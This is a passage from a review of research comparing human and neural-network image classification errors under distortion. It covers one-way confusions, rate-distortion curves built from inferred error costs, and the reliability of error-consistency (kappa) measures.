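| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on many noise-like distortions | 58% | 0.025 |

People had weak one-way confusions between many pairs of categories, while networks had strong ones between fewer pairs. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories, and the most common one changed with the distortion. This fits the 2017 finding that AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost all very noisy pictures as bottles.

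Training on distortions removed the strong one-way confusions, but the remaining ones were less widespread than people's. But these networks were also more accurate than people, and making fewer errors would by itself tend to lower both the strength and the breadth of the confusions. Breadth is also easily distorted, because it counts even tiny differences, and a single stray click can produce one.

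Caglar and colleagues then examined some of the models that score highest on error consistency, including CLIP. When they combined the results for each distortion across its strengths, breadth was 50% for these models and 92% for people. A model can therefore agree relatively well with people about which pictures are hard and still confuse different categories than people do.

In a related study, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, used rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much information a system must keep to limit its errors. The rate is how much an answer reveals about the true category, in bits. Distortion here means the average cost of the errors. Nobody knows what a confusion "costs" a person or a network, so the researchers inferred the costs from the answers, assuming that costlier confusions are rarer:

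P(answer y for category x) is proportional to P(y) · exp(−λ · cost(x, y))

Here P(y) is how often the system gives answer y overall, and λ sets how strongly it avoids errors with high penalties. Suppose the penalty is 2 for calling a cat a dog, 4 for calling it a car and 0 for a correct answer, and the three answers are equally common overall. With λ = 1, the system shown a cat answers "cat" about 87% of the time, "dog" 12% and "car" 2%. With λ = 0.5, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the answers carry less information and the average penalty is higher.

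Varying λ traces a curve of information rate against error. The slope shows how much more information the system needs to reduce its errors slightly. The curvature shows how quickly that slope changes, so high curvature means that errors increase abruptly as information is lost.

Standard convolutional networks had steeper and more abrupt curves than people, even where accuracy was similar. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its curve was also steeper and more abrupt. Vision transformers were the only family whose curvature did not differ significantly from people's. Networks trained on one distortion, or on many noise-like ones, were more accurate than people and had a similar slope, but their curvature was lower because noise training had made their curves more gradual than people's.

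These curves depend on inferred costs, and different sets of costs can fit the same confusions. In their study of one-way confusions, Caglar and colleagues also found that accuracy explained most of the link between those confusions and the shape of the curve. The curves are therefore weaker evidence than a direct count of the confusions people and networks make.

### Can shared errors reveal shared features?

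Even perfect agreement would not prove that a network and a person use the same features. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared the problem to two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in the same order by different steps. Similarly, tall grass can hide both a cat's outline and its fur, so a person who relies on the outline and a network that relies on the fur might both fail on the same picture.

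Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the human-like errors of convolutional networks under mild distortion. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so observers relying on different cues can give the same answers. People may also use some texture when it is still visible.

Low agreement is stronger evidence, but it isn't decisive either. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a κ of zero rules out a shared strategy, but this is true only if the errors depend on the picture. Two people who used the same features and failed only through lapses of attention would make errors on random pictures, so their κ would be about zero.

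Such lapses also lower the κ between people, so a network's κ needs to be compared with that. On the six unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C, Li and colleagues found that κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. But only one person saw each picture, so these values can't be compared with the κ between people.

Error consistency is least reliable for mild noise, because people make so few errors. Some conditions of the 2021 experiments had 160 pictures, so a person who is right 95% of the time would make only eight errors. If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero however the other performs. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Even with 400 answers, the confidence interval for one pair of observers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in 2021. That gap is detectable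 because it is an average over many people and conditions. The evidence on shared errors is therefore much better for noise that people find hard than for noise they barely notice.

Researchers can directly test how a network's errors relate to its internal features, because they can record every unit. Caglar and colleagues did this for 15 networks and four kinds of distortion, including uniform noise. They compared the inferred penalty for each confusion with how differently the network represented the two categories. The typical correlation was positive but tiny, rising from 0.04 in early layers to 0.09 in the last. The area under the rate-distortion curve had a stronger correlation, 0.41 after controlling for accuracy, with how far apart the categories were in the next-to-last layer. A network's mistakes thus give some information about how well it separates categories overall, but very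 little about which features it uses to tell two particular categories apart.
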